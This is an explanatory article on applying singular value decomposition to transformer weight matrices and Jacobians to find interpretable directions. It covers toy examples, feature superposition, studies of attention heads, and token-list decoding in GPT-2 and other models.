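# Singular value decomposition of transformer weights and Jacobians as a way to find interpretable directions

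## What a singular value decomposition shows about a transformer

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms, ranked from strongest to weakest. Each term pairs an input direction with the output direction that the matrix maps it to. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what computations trained neural networks perform, apply SVD to transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. They hope that the paired directions are meaningful, so that one pair might, for example, map names of countries to names of capitals.

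SVD can decompose the weight matrices that make up most of a transformer. It can also decompose the transformer's Jacobian at a given input, which is the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in that input. The transformer as a whole has no SVD because it is not a matrix.

The SVD was first used in machine learning to analyse data. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, is an SVD of the centred data table. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, applied it to the vectors that represent words in language models. They also suspected that some matrix decomposition would help summarize a model's weights, but had not settled on one. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, then translated the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model,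 into vocabulary without running the model, and others soon applied the SVD to the same kind of weights. The SVD has also been applied to Jacobians. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, used it on a modified Jacobian of a whole language model at a single input, adapting a technique from 2019 work on image-denoising networks. A method that averages Jacobians over a thousand prompts followed in 2026.

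### The parts of a decoder transformer

A decoder transformer predicts the next token of a text. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in GPT-2. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its token embedding. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

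A component "reads" a direction when it takes the dot product of the residual stream with that direction, which gives a single number for how much of the direction the stream contains. It "writes" a direction when it adds a multiple of that direction to the stream.

Attention heads are one of the two kinds of component between a transformer's embedding and unembedding. They move information from one token position to another. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, a head adds to position i the sum over j of A_ij · W_OV · x_j. The number A_ij is how strongly position i attends to position j. W_OV, the OV matrix, is the product of the head's value and output weights, and it determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. The attention numbers depend on a separate matrix, W_QK, which is the product of the head's query and key weights. The model computes a score x_iᵀ · W_QK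 · x_j for each pair of positions, then normalizes the scores for each i so that they sum to one. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head attends to is separable from what it moves, so one can study the two matrices separately.

In the smallest GPT-2, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but each attention head works in only 64. A head's OV matrix is 768 by 768, so it could in principle respond to 768 independent directions in the stream, but it responds to at most 64, and the rest of the stream doesn't affect its output.

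The other component is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to map back to the stream. Because of the nonlinear function, no single matrix represents the whole MLP, so people decompose its weight matrices one at a time.

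Before each component, a normalization step divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size. Studies of weights mostly leave this step out because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, the fixed part of the normalization can be merged into the neighbouring weights, leaving only a scale factor that varies with the input. The step is harder to ignore in a study of Jacobians, because dividing by a quantity that depends on the input is a nonlinear operation.

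### Splitting a matrix into read and write directions

For a matrix A the decomposition is

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each v is a read direction, each u a write direction, and each σ a singular value, the strength of the pair. All the directions have length one. The read directions are mutually orthogonal, and so are the write directions. Textbooks call the read directions right singular vectors and the write directions left singular vectors. That holds for maps that act on column vectors; Dar and colleagues use row vectors, for which the names swap.

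The terms can be found one at a time, in order. The vector v₁ is the one that A turns into the longest output, among all vectors of length one. The length of that output is σ₁, and its direction is u₁. The next term comes from the same search among vectors orthogonal to v₁. The search repeats, each time among vectors orthogonal to all those already found, until A maps every remaining vector to zero.

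The matrix with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1) sends (0.71, 0.71), the unit vector along (1, 1), to (2.83, 0), and no other unit vector gets a longer output. The remaining perpendicular direction is (1, −1), whose unit vector goes to (0, −1.41). The first pair therefore reads the sum of the two inputs and writes it to the first output with strength 2.83. The second pair reads the first input minus the second and writes it, with a minus sign, to the second output with strength 1.41. The input (3, 1) has components of 2.83 and 1.41 along the two read directions. Multiplying each by its singular value gives 8 and 2, and the second pair's minus sign makes the output (8, −2), the same as applying the matrix directly.

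This small example shows two reasons for caution. First, the signs of the singular vectors are arbitrary, because flipping both vectors in a pair leaves the sum unchanged, so an analyst has to look at both ends of a direction. Second, a singular value measures the gain along a direction, not how much the inputs use that direction. If all the inputs are close to (10, −10), the second, weaker pair produces nearly all of the output.

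An eigendecomposition finds directions that a matrix only scales. Elhage and colleagues used it to find attention heads that copy tokens. This works for copying because the output matches the input. But eigenvectors need not be orthogonal, and some matrices, like the example above, have no real ones. Every matrix has an SVD, and its input and output directions can differ, which suits a component that turns one thing into another.

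The SVD also suits the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special standing. Rotating the whole space and adjusting every weight matrix to match leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The singular directions rotate with the space, so they don't depend on the arbitrary choice of rotation. They do depend on how length is measured, so stretching some coordinates relative to others changes them. In many models, the fixed scaling in normalization stretches coordinates this way, so two analysts can get different directions from the same head if only one of them has merged that scaling into the weights.

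The rank of a matrix counts its non-zero singular values, but it is a poor guide to how many of the pairs matter, because a tiny change to the matrix can make a zero singular value slightly positive and raise the count. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) discusses the usual substitute, the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the example, this is (8 + 2) / 8 = 1.25. The stable rank lies between 1 and the rank, and it equals the rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal. If each singular value is half the one before it, the stable rank never exceeds 4/3, however large the matrix.

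A low stable rank doesn't mean that a matrix lets only a few directions through. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 2, although 101 directions get through it. Stable rank measures how much the largest singular value dominates, not whether the model could do without the rest. Ipsen and Saibaba also show that multiplying by an invertible matrix, which doesn't change the plain rank, can move the stable rank from its minimum to its maximum, so stable ranks are only comparable between matrices prepared in the same way.

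### From a direction to a list of tokens

A singular vector is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers whose meaning isn't apparent from reading them. Researchers usually decode it by listing the vocabulary tokens whose embedding or unembedding vectors are closest to it. For a write direction, they take the dot product with every token's unembedding vector. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the direction would promote most if it reached the end of the model unaltered. For a read direction, it is natural to compare with the token embeddings instead, to find which tokens would trigger it. (In GPT-2, one matrix serves as both embedding and unembedding.) Golden also makes these comparisons, matching right singular vectors to input tokens and left ones to output tokens.

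In the QK matrix, the left and right singular vectors are both read directions. Each term of the decomposition adds σ · (x_i · u) · (v · x_j) to an attention score, where u reads from the token that attends, x_i, and v reads from the token that may receive attention, x_j. This step writes nothing to the residual stream.

Decoding at inner layers makes sense because the residual stream is a sum. A vector that a head adds at layer 5 is still there at the unembedding unless a later layer cancels it, so it acts directly on the logits regardless of what else later layers do with it. Dar and colleagues rely on this when they treat the hidden state (the residual stream at some layer) as if it were the output of the last layer. Decoding hidden states this way is called the logit lens.

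Later layers also read that vector, though, and turn it into other things, and the earlier it enters the stream, the more of its effect takes this indirect route. *Gears level mental models of transformer interpretability*, a forum post, describes the stream both as a channel between layers and as a gradual build-up of the output, and notes that the two pictures are compatible. A direction that serves mainly as a message to some later layer need not resemble any word. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that the logit lens is reasonable in late layers and degrades in earlier ones, which fits. (Read directions may well have the opposite problem. At the first layer the stream holds little besides the current token's embedding, so comparing a read direction with the embeddings makes good sense there and less later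 on.)

Elhage and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the embeddings and unembeddings of models with many dimensions and found that both occupied a fairly small fraction of the space. A singular vector in the remaining dimensions has no token close to it. Decoding it still returns a list of tokens, because some token always scores highest, and a reader who expects a theme may find one. A list with an apparent theme is therefore weak evidence that the direction is interpretable until someone has compared it with lists for random directions.

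### Weights, Jacobians and averages of Jacobians

Weight matrices, such as OV and QK matrices, are the simplest thing to decompose. They are the same for every input, so the analyst needs no text. But they leave out the rest of the model. An OV matrix determines what a head would write if it attended to a token, but not whether the head ever attends to that token or how later layers use the result.

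A Jacobian includes those other parts. It is the matrix of partial derivatives of a function with several inputs and outputs, so the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. Multiplying it by a small change in the input gives approximately the resulting change in the output. For example, the function that turns (x, y) into (2xy, y − x) has a Jacobian with rows (2y, 2x) and (−1, 1). At the point (1, 1), this is the matrix from the worked example. At (1, −1), the rows are (−2, 2) and (−1, 1), and the decomposition is quite different. The matrix now sends (1, 1), previously the strongest read direction, to zero, and responds only to the part of an input change that lies along (1, −1).

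In a transformer, the inputs may be the token embeddings of a prompt and the output the final residual stream. The Jacobian then consists of one matrix per token, each 3,072 by 3,072 in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. This ordinary Jacobian describes how small changes to the input affect the output, but multiplying it by the input does not generally reproduce the output. In the toy function, the output at (1, 1) is (2, 0), while the Jacobian times (1, 1) gives (4, 0). Golden solves this with the detached Jacobian, which holds the attention weights, gates and normalization factors at their values for the given input, so that multiplying the matrices by that input returns the output. Both kinds of Jacobian are specific to one prompt and must be recomputed for a new one.

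Gurnee and colleagues object that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with its particular use of that concept in that prompt. They average ordinary Jacobians over a thousand prompts and many token positions to get one matrix for each layer, which maps that layer's residual stream to the final one. Their Jacobian lens applies this matrix to a hidden state, then applies normalization and the unembedding to read the result as tokens. The logit lens is the special case in which the matrix is the identity. Averaging helps at depths where the logit lens fails, but in roughly the first third of the model the readouts remain noisy and mostly uninterpretable.

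Averaging Jacobians can change or remove the directions found in the individual matrices. The mean of the two toy Jacobians has rows (0, 2) and (−1, 1), and its strongest read direction is about (0.23, −0.97). That is 32 degrees from the strongest read direction at (1, −1) and 58 degrees from the one at (1, 1). *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains that singular vectors are nonlinear functions of a matrix, so those of an average can differ greatly from those of the matrices averaged. A pair that writes in one direction for half the prompts and in the opposite direction for the other half vanishes from the average.

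The SVD would give just as many directions for a matrix of random numbers, so finding them doesn't show that they are interpretable. At a minimum, a direction is interpretable if a person can look at its decoded tokens and name what they share. A stricter standard requires the direction to be a feature, meaning that it represents a single property the model uses. Removing it should then change the model's behaviour in the way the name predicts. The SVD's directions may not meet this standard because the method makes them orthogonal, while the model's features need not be, especially if the model stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

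The singular vectors of a weight matrix do not depend on the input, by construction, though it remains open whether the model makes much use of a given pair of singular vectors on ordinary text. The directions from a single-input Jacobian may be specific to that input. For example, a read direction that decodes to "bridge" on a prompt about a bridge may reflect little more than the prompt. Averaged Jacobians give directions that are common to all the prompts by definition, but any one forward pass may not use them.

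## When singular vectors match features, in theory and in toy models

Even if a model stores its features as directions, the singular vectors of a matrix match those features only if the features it reads are orthogonal and the directions it writes them to are orthogonal too. The matrix must also scale the features by clearly different amounts, and its rank must be at least the number of features. Whether the vectors match further depends on the units in which the analyst measures the residual stream.

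Features don't have to line up with individual neurons, though. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of two orthogonal features that are both rotated by 45 degrees. Every neuron then responds to both features, but rotating back restores the original code exactly. The SVD can find a rotation like this because its singular vectors rotate with the space, but it can't undo an overlap between the features themselves.

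### Features that overlap

Suppose w₁ and w₂ are two features of length one, 60 degrees apart, and a map reads each feature and writes it to its own output. If w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.87), the matrix of this map has w₁ and w₂ as its rows. Because the two features play the same role, the strongest read direction lies halfway between them, along w₁ + w₂, with singular value √(1 + cos 60°) = 1.22. The other read direction is w₁ − w₂, with singular value √(1 − cos 60°) = 0.71. Neither direction matches a feature, since the first is 30 degrees from both features and the second is 60 degrees from w₁ and from −w₂.

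The write directions are also wrong, even though the two outputs are orthogonal. The pair that reads the sum writes equally to both outputs, and the pair that reads the difference writes to them with opposite signs.

An analyst could easily miss this mistake. If w₁ stood for cats and w₂ for dogs, the sum might decode to a list of words about pets, and the difference to cat words at one end and dog words at the other. Both lists have a theme, but the map has no separate output for pets. Removing the sum direction from the input w₁ changes the two outputs from (1, 0.5) to (0.25, −0.25), which weakens the cat output and reverses the sign of the dog output.

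When the strengths are unequal, the strongest read direction lies closer to the stronger feature. If the map responds to w₁ three times as strongly as to w₂, the strongest read direction is only 3 degrees from w₁. The second read direction has to be perpendicular to the first, so it is 33 degrees from w₂.

How much real features overlap probably depends on how related they are. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so unrelated features may be nearly orthogonal by chance. Related features can overlap more, and an SVD would blur them together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. When the compression is tight or the training favours small weights, correlated features can overlap in ways that help the reconstruction, and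 words with related meanings form clusters.

### Strengths that nearly tie

If two singular values are equal, the SVD determines only the planes that their read and write directions span. One can rotate the two read directions within their plane, rotate the two write directions by the same angle, and get the same matrix back. If the values are merely close, a little noise can rotate the directions by a large angle. For example, the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has singular vectors along the axes, but changing both zeros to 0.01 rotates them by 32 degrees. The same change to the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1 rotates them by about half a degree.

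Near-orthogonality is therefore not enough for the read directions to match the features. If w₁ and w₂ are 88 degrees apart and the map responds to them equally, the read directions are still their sum and difference, each about 45 degrees from both features. If the map responds to w₁ 10 percent more strongly, each read direction is within about 10 degrees of one of the features.

The problem came up in 2022, after researchers decomposed the OV matrices of GPT-2 medium and decoded the results into lists of tokens. A reader noticed that in a plot of one head's singular values, nearly all of them seemed to be about 10 or about 0. If so, the individual directions would mean little, and only their joint span would be well defined. One of the researchers replied that the plot was misleading because the OV matrix has rank 64, and on a logarithmic scale the sharp drop after the 64th value made all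 the earlier ones look alike. A new plot of just those 64 values showed a roughly exponential decay to about 0.6, with no value very close to its neighbour.

The reply rules out a general tie among the singular values, but a small overlap between features could still turn the singular vectors well away from them. If the values fall from about 10 to 0.6 by a constant ratio, each is about 4 percent smaller than the one before. For two features that are 88 degrees apart and differ in strength by 4 percent, the singular vectors would be about 20 degrees from the features.

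### More features than the rank allows

The SVD of a matrix gives at most as many pairs of singular vectors as the matrix's rank. The limit is 64 for an attention head in GPT-2, and 768 for any matrix that acts on a 768-dimensional residual stream. If the model represents thousands of features in superposition, most of them can't have their own singular vector.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to it. The matrix with these five vectors as columns has rank three. The singular vector with singular value 1.41 lies along the heads–tails axis, so the decomposition recovers that axis correctly. The other two singular values are both 1.22, and their singular vectors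 lie in the plane of the triangle. Because these two values are equal, any two perpendicular directions in that plane are equally valid singular vectors, and at most one of them can point to a corner.

But the SVD does find the plane, and Ivanov and colleagues argue that such shared subspaces are better units of analysis than single directions. They prove that if a toy model uses the full capacity of its dimensions, each feature lies entirely within one subspace whose directions share a singular value. In 3,200 training runs, with 1,024 features represented in 16 to 512 dimensions, the models came close to full capacity, although some rarely active features spread over several subspaces. Nobody has yet shown that language models use their capacity this fully.

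The rank limit also appears on a larger scale in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) analyses this model with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and express each activation as a sum of a few of them. Of 82,525 dictionary directions across 18 layers, only 189, or 0.2 percent, had a cosine above 0.7 with any of the top 50 SVD axes of their layer. This is partly because there are only 900 such axes, so even one match for every axis would give a share of just 1.1 percent. The SVD was also applied to activations, not to weights or Jacobians.

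### The choice of units

The strongest singular pair of the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1) reads the sum of the two inputs. If we measure the second input in units half as large, its value doubles, and we can compensate by halving the matrix's second column. The function stays the same, but the strongest pair now reads a combination in which the first input counts about 1.4 times as much as the second, when both are measured in the original units.

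*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about networks in general. An invertible linear change to a representation, with a matching change to the weights that read it, can change the angles between directions without changing the network's function. Whether two features are orthogonal is therefore partly a matter of convention. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that the claim that a model represents properties linearly doesn't involve angles or lengths. Those are introduced by methods such as principal component analysis and the SVD, which need a measure of length to rank their directions.

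In a transformer, the choice of convention is limited. The normalization step divides by the Euclidean length of the residual stream, so stretching the stream would change what the model computes. An analyst can stretch only the normalized vector that a head takes as input.

The SVD separates the two features at 60 degrees perfectly if their strengths differ and the coordinates of an input x are its dot products w₁ · x and w₂ · x. The matrix is then diagonal, and each feature has its own axis. But an analyst has to know the features to choose these coordinates. Some researchers have looked for a principled choice instead. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the "causal inner product", which redefines angles with the aim of making concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently. Early results seemed to confirm that it did, but later work weakened this evidence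 by observing that even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions.

### Why training might produce a match

Singular vectors can fail to match features in many ways, so any match needs an explanation. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) propose in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* that training causes the match. They study QK matrices, whose left singular vectors read from the attending token (the query) and right singular vectors from the token it attends to (the key).

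Franco and colleagues' toy model extends an autoencoder that Anthropic researchers built in 2022 to study superposition. It has 20 features in 10 dimensions. A token is a sum of randomly chosen features, each with a random strength, and the model has to recover the strengths from the sum. Franco and colleagues add an attention head and choose which features it should attend to. In the simplest case, the head should attend when the query contains feature w₀ and the key contains feature w₁. Training adjusts the features and the head together to reduce errors in both reconstruction and attention.

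Without the head, the 20 features settle into 10 opposite pairs, one for each dimension. With it, the QK matrix has one large singular value, whose left singular vector matches w₀ and whose right singular vector matches w₁. These two features also move and become orthogonal to all the others.

A theorem covers the case in which the features stay fixed and only the head learns. It assumes that each token is a sum of features, that each feature appears independently with the same probability, and that the features span the whole space. If the head should respond only to x₁ in the query together with y₁ in the key, the best QK matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors are

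u ∝ (XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁ and v ∝ (YYᵀ)⁻¹y₁

where the columns of X are the features that can occur in queries and the columns of Y those that can occur in keys. If the features are spread evenly in all directions (isotropic), XXᵀ and YYᵀ are multiples of the identity matrix, and the singular vectors point exactly along x₁ and y₁.

If they aren't, the inverse matters. When X contains just the two features at 60 degrees, (XXᵀ)⁻¹w₁ is perpendicular to w₂ and 30 degrees from w₁. It is a good detector for w₁ because it doesn't respond to w₂, but it isn't the direction along which the model stores w₁. More generally, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* treats a vector that measures a property and a vector that adds the property to an activation as different kinds of object, although both are lists of numbers of the same length.

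The exact theorem is also narrower than its summary suggests. With more features than dimensions, a head generally can't give a score of one to the right pair and zero to every other. So Franco and colleagues take the target attention from a second head, whose matrix already has the form shown above, and prove that the training loss has its only minimum at that same matrix. This target is reasonable, because the matrix is the least-squares approximation to the ideal scores. But the form of the singular vectors then comes from the target, and the proof shows that the head would learn to copy it.

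A further theorem allows small departures from isotropy. If XXᵀ is a multiple of I + E, where E measures the unevenness, the theorem bounds the angle between singular vector and feature in terms of E's largest singular value. When that value is 0.05 for both queries and keys, the angle is at most about 15 degrees. Above about 0.11, the bound allows any angle. Franco and colleagues estimated this value for GPT-2, using sparse autoencoder dictionaries in place of the unknown features, and got 10 to 55 depending on the layer, so the theorem doesn't limit the angle in GPT-2.

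They instead ran an experiment in which they froze the toy features, stretched them along one direction until the unevenness reached 50, and trained only the head. The average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. This match is weaker than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees, and the average uses each feature's best match among ten singular vectors in ten dimensions, where even a random direction would score about 0.6 on average. Multiplying the singular vectors by XXᵀ, to undo the inverse in the theorem, improved the match significantly, but that correction requires some knowledge of the features.

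### Several features in one head

The orthogonality problem also arises when a head detects several pairs of features. In the toy model, training solves it by moving the features. In a run with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest, all 40 features of interest matched singular vectors, and the singular values followed the intended strengths of the pairs.

A smaller run with four pairs shows how this happens. The singular vector for the strongest pair aligned with its feature by about step 1,500 of 10,000. The next singular vector kept moving until about step 4,000, and then the second feature abruptly shifted towards being orthogonal to the first. Franco and colleagues attribute the shift to the reconstruction error, which grows when features overlap. They prove for a simplified case with two pairs that a penalty on overlap makes the second key feature orthogonal to the first,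 provided that this does not worsen attention.

The match held across changes in the number of features, the size of the head, the context length, the random seed and the balance between the two errors. It also held with rotary position encoding, a common scheme that makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. It broke down when features became so rare that the pairs the head should learn seldom appeared.

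However, two aspects of the set-up favour a match. The training loss includes a reconstruction error, which directly rewards orthogonal features. Language models are trained to predict tokens and have no such term, though overlap between features presumably reduces their accuracy too. Also, every run with several pairs gave them different target strengths, such as 24, 21, 18 and 15. This avoids the near ties that would leave the singular vectors undetermined, but it isn't obvious that the features in a real head differ so clearly in strength.

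The ranking may also explain what happens when a head has more pairs to detect than dimensions. Franco and colleagues gave a head with five dimensions up to ten pairs. The strongest pairs each kept their own singular vector, and the rest shared the weakest one, where the head could not tell them apart. Most singular vectors therefore still matched a single feature, but if ten pairs follow this pattern exactly, only four have their own vector and the other six share the fifth.

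The overload was less orderly in another toy attention head. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained a head to find the token that matched a query in two hidden variables, each with several dimensions. For each variable, they applied the SVD to the difference between the products of queries and keys that matched in it and the products of those that didn't, rather than to the weights. This recovered each variable's number of dimensions and the subspace that held it, as long as the two variables together fitted into the head. When they didn't fit, components of both variables interacted throughout. No part of either variable was less important than the rest, so there were no obvious candidates to crowd together. Unlike an SVD of the weights, the method also requires specifying the variables in advance.

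### A test in GPT-2 and Pythia

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues test an indirect prediction. An attention score is a sum with one term for each singular pair of the QK matrix. If each pair detects one feature of the query and one of the key, and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should make up most of the score. Since attention depends on how a token's score compares with those of other tokens, they decompose the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of the rest.

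The first test used Pythia-160M, a small model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. The prompt mentions Simon and Andrew and ends as Simon is about to give something away, so the model should name Andrew. In the 12 heads that earlier work had linked to this task, one to four singular pairs were typically enough to reach the full difference in score, and the number needed fell during training. Across 128 prompts of the same type, most of the GPT-2 heads tested also needed few pairs.

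A few large singular values could produce this result without any match to features. But the largest terms often came from pairs with some of the smallest singular values, and randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed the concentration that had developed during training. This is good evidence that training adapts the singular directions to the tokens a head attends to. It also means that an analyst who inspects only the strongest few directions may miss the ones that matter. The importance of weak pairs fits poorly with the toy model, where the strongest pairs detect the most important features and an overloaded head crowds the rest into the weakest pair.

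The counts are probably too low. Each count is the size of the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches the total, and terms can be negative. If the terms are 5, 4, −4 and −3, the total is 2. The first term alone exceeds that, so the count is 1, although all four terms matter.

A small number of terms also doesn't show that each direction is a single feature. In the 60-degree example, an input that contains both features equally lies exactly along their sum, so one singular pair accounts for the entire output. Features that usually occur together could produce the same pattern in a language model. Franco and colleagues similarly acknowledge that some singular vectors may follow directions common to many features.

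### What a single matrix leaves open

A Jacobian that spans many layers is a harder case than one attention head, because it combines everything those layers do. Suppose that the layers act roughly as a sum of simple steps. Each step reads one feature v, applies a nonlinear function to the result and writes it along a direction u. The Jacobian is then

J = α₁u₁v₁ᵀ + α₂u₂v₂ᵀ + α₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each α is the strength of a step. This has the same form as an SVD, and if the v's are orthogonal, the u's are orthogonal and the strengths all differ, it is the SVD. A small departure from these conditions does little harm as long as the singular values are well separated.

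Unless the directions are required to be orthogonal, many different sets of them can produce the same matrix. For example, the map with features at 60 degrees can be written exactly as a sum of two terms that read w₁ and w₂, or as a sum of two terms that read their normalized sum and difference. The matrix alone doesn't determine which pair is the features, so any algorithm would need a further assumption about what features are like to choose between them. The same is true of a weight matrix, so even if training does make the features of some heads orthogonal, we can't confirm it from their matrices alone.

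Second derivatives can supply the missing information, and researchers proposed in late 2024 to use them for this purpose. Suppose that the first output is t + t²/2, where t = w₁ · x, and the second output is the same function of w₂ · x. At x = 0, the Jacobian is the familiar 60-degree matrix. But if one adds a times the first output to b times the second, the second derivatives of the result form the matrix

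a·w₁w₁ᵀ + b·w₂w₂ᵀ

This has rank one only if a or b is zero, and then its only direction is w₂ or w₁, respectively. The features are now identifiable, even though they aren't orthogonal.

In a real model, the second derivatives form a three-dimensional array, and the task is to split it into terms that each involve one feature. In theory, this can recover more features than there are dimensions. If the feature directions are random, the number of features that a known algorithm can recover grows roughly as the dimension to the power 1.5. But its running time grows as about the sixth power of the dimension, which is far too slow for language models. A faster algorithm is guaranteed to work only when there are far fewer features than dimensions. A third algorithm replaces the second derivatives with a function that reflects derivatives of every order, and has no known guarantee.

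All of these methods assume that the layers behave like a sum of simple steps, with only a small error. The version that uses only second derivatives also misses features that the layers pass on purely linearly. These features have second derivatives of zero, so they appear in the Jacobian but not in the array.

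## Studies that read weight matrices without running the model

These studies require only a model's weights and vocabulary, and an ordinary computer can decompose every attention head of a small model within minutes. Many researchers have decomposed the weights, decoded the strongest directions and looked at the results, though a matrix alone isn't enough to determine which directions are features.

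### How to decode a head and an MLP

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions, and 64 dimensions per head. To study a head, the analyst takes the SVD of its OV matrix, which gives up to 64 pairs of directions. The analyst then decodes each write direction by printing the 10 or 20 tokens that score highest, and ideally the lowest-scoring ones too. A person or a language model judges whether the tokens share a theme.

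For an MLP, the analyst decomposes the input and output weights separately. The input weights map the 1,024 dimensions of the residual stream to 4,096 hidden neurons. Their read directions lie in the stream and can be decoded into tokens, but their write directions are patterns of activity over the neurons and can't be. The output weights map the neurons back to the stream, so only their write directions can be decoded. The analyst therefore gets token lists for what the MLP reads and what it writes, but nothing that connects the two. For an attention head, the OV matrix connects what the head reads to what it writes.

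### Token lists from GPT-2

Researchers who decomposed GPT-2 medium's weights in 2022 found many word lists with an obvious theme. One head in layer 22 mostly concerned written culture, with separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and Twitter. Another head in that layer was about places, though one direction listed computer operating systems. A third head had no overall subject, but it had directions for rain, killing and dogs, and words about fire appeared opposite words about ice. Other heads showed little beyond punctuation patterns.

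The method didn't work on QK matrices. The researchers suspected that attention depends more on syntax than on meaning, so QK directions don't correspond to words. Directions can still affect the model's computation without decoding into words. This fits the tests by Franco and colleagues, in which a few singular pairs of a QK matrix often accounted for a head's attention.

To measure how common the themes were, the researchers spent about six hours reading 960 lists, one for each of the 40 strongest directions of the input weights in all 24 MLPs. They counted a list as readable if roughly 70 to 80 percent of its tokens fitted a single theme, and they rejected lists with two clear themes. The share of readable lists rose almost steadily with depth. In the later layers, about 70 to 80 percent of the top 50 directions were readable, while around layer 5 and below most were not.

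The strongest direction usually sorted tokens by frequency rather than by theme, with the most frequent tokens, such as "the" and "and", at one end and the least frequent at the other. Themes also became less clear further down the ranking. OV directions often became unreadable after about the 30th, and MLP directions by about the 100th.

Labelling 50 directions for every head in the same model would have taken about 100 hours, so the researchers tried to automate the work. They asked GPT-3 to name the theme of each list and used a second prompt to check the answer. Among the 30 strongest directions of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large, 40–50 percent passed the check in early layers and 80–90 percent in late ones. The strongest direction passed about as often as the others, which contradicts the hand labels.

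The prompt may be partly responsible. One of its worked examples paired a list of very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "a" and a comma, with the wrong answer that most of them are prepositions. This encouraged GPT-3 to accept the kind of list that the human labellers had rejected. The researchers also warned that GPT-3 tended to describe themes that weren't there, and that their second prompt only partly corrected this. The hand count is more trustworthy, but it depends on a subjective threshold applied by the people proposing the method.

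### Themes that come from the vocabulary

As a control, the researchers decoded matrices of random numbers and found no themes, so the themes in GPT-2 are not just patterns that a reader can find in any list of tokens. This does not show whether the head uses the individual directions in its computations.

A commenter on the 2022 results compared them to latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents. It starts from a table with a row for each word and a column for each document, in which each cell counts how often the word occurs in the document. After some reweighting to play down common words, the SVD of this table also gives readable dimensions, at least if one rotates them afterwards. Words about the same subject tend to occur in the same documents, and the SVD picks this up. The table doesn't compute anything, so a readable list of tokens is weak evidence of computation.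 (The commenter was undecided between this conclusion and another one, that much of what we call semantic processing in humans is itself just simple statistical association.)

A transformer's unembedding matrix has a row for each token. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, decomposed this matrix in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. The matrix's output singular vectors have one score per token, so they need no decoding. Many of the 30 strongest had themes. GPT-OSS had one for software terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies". Gemma had one for plural French adjectives and another for adverbs such as "ironically" and "inevitably".

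Token vectors cluster by theme, whatever the heads and MLPs do. A head's write direction only has to point roughly towards one of these clusters for its list of decoded tokens to have a theme. Random directions within the 64-dimensional space that the head writes to would be a better control than a random matrix. If they decoded as well as the singular directions, the themes would be a property of the whole space rather than of the singular directions.

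Miyashita also scored each direction by the average cosine between the vectors of its top 20 tokens. The mean score over 30 directions was 0.14 for GPT-OSS, 0.25 for Qwen and 0.39 for Gemma. Selection inflates these scores, because the top tokens are the ones whose vectors extend furthest along the same direction. The top tokens of a high-scoring direction also needn't share a meaning. For several of Qwen's highest-scoring directions, they are Korean characters that share only their script.

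Gemma's highest score, 0.88, belongs to tokens with the long s of old printing, such as "itſelf". Miyashita infers that Google trained Gemma on a large volume of historical documents. But the score could also result from these tokens being rare. Tokens that seldom occur in training get few updates of their own, so many of them may end up with similar vectors, and Miyashita describes something like this for little-used tokens in Qwen. The top tokens for the strongest direction of one GPT-2 head also seemed to be the least frequent ones. A reader later recognized one of them, "GoldMagikarp", as part of a token known for making models behave erratically.

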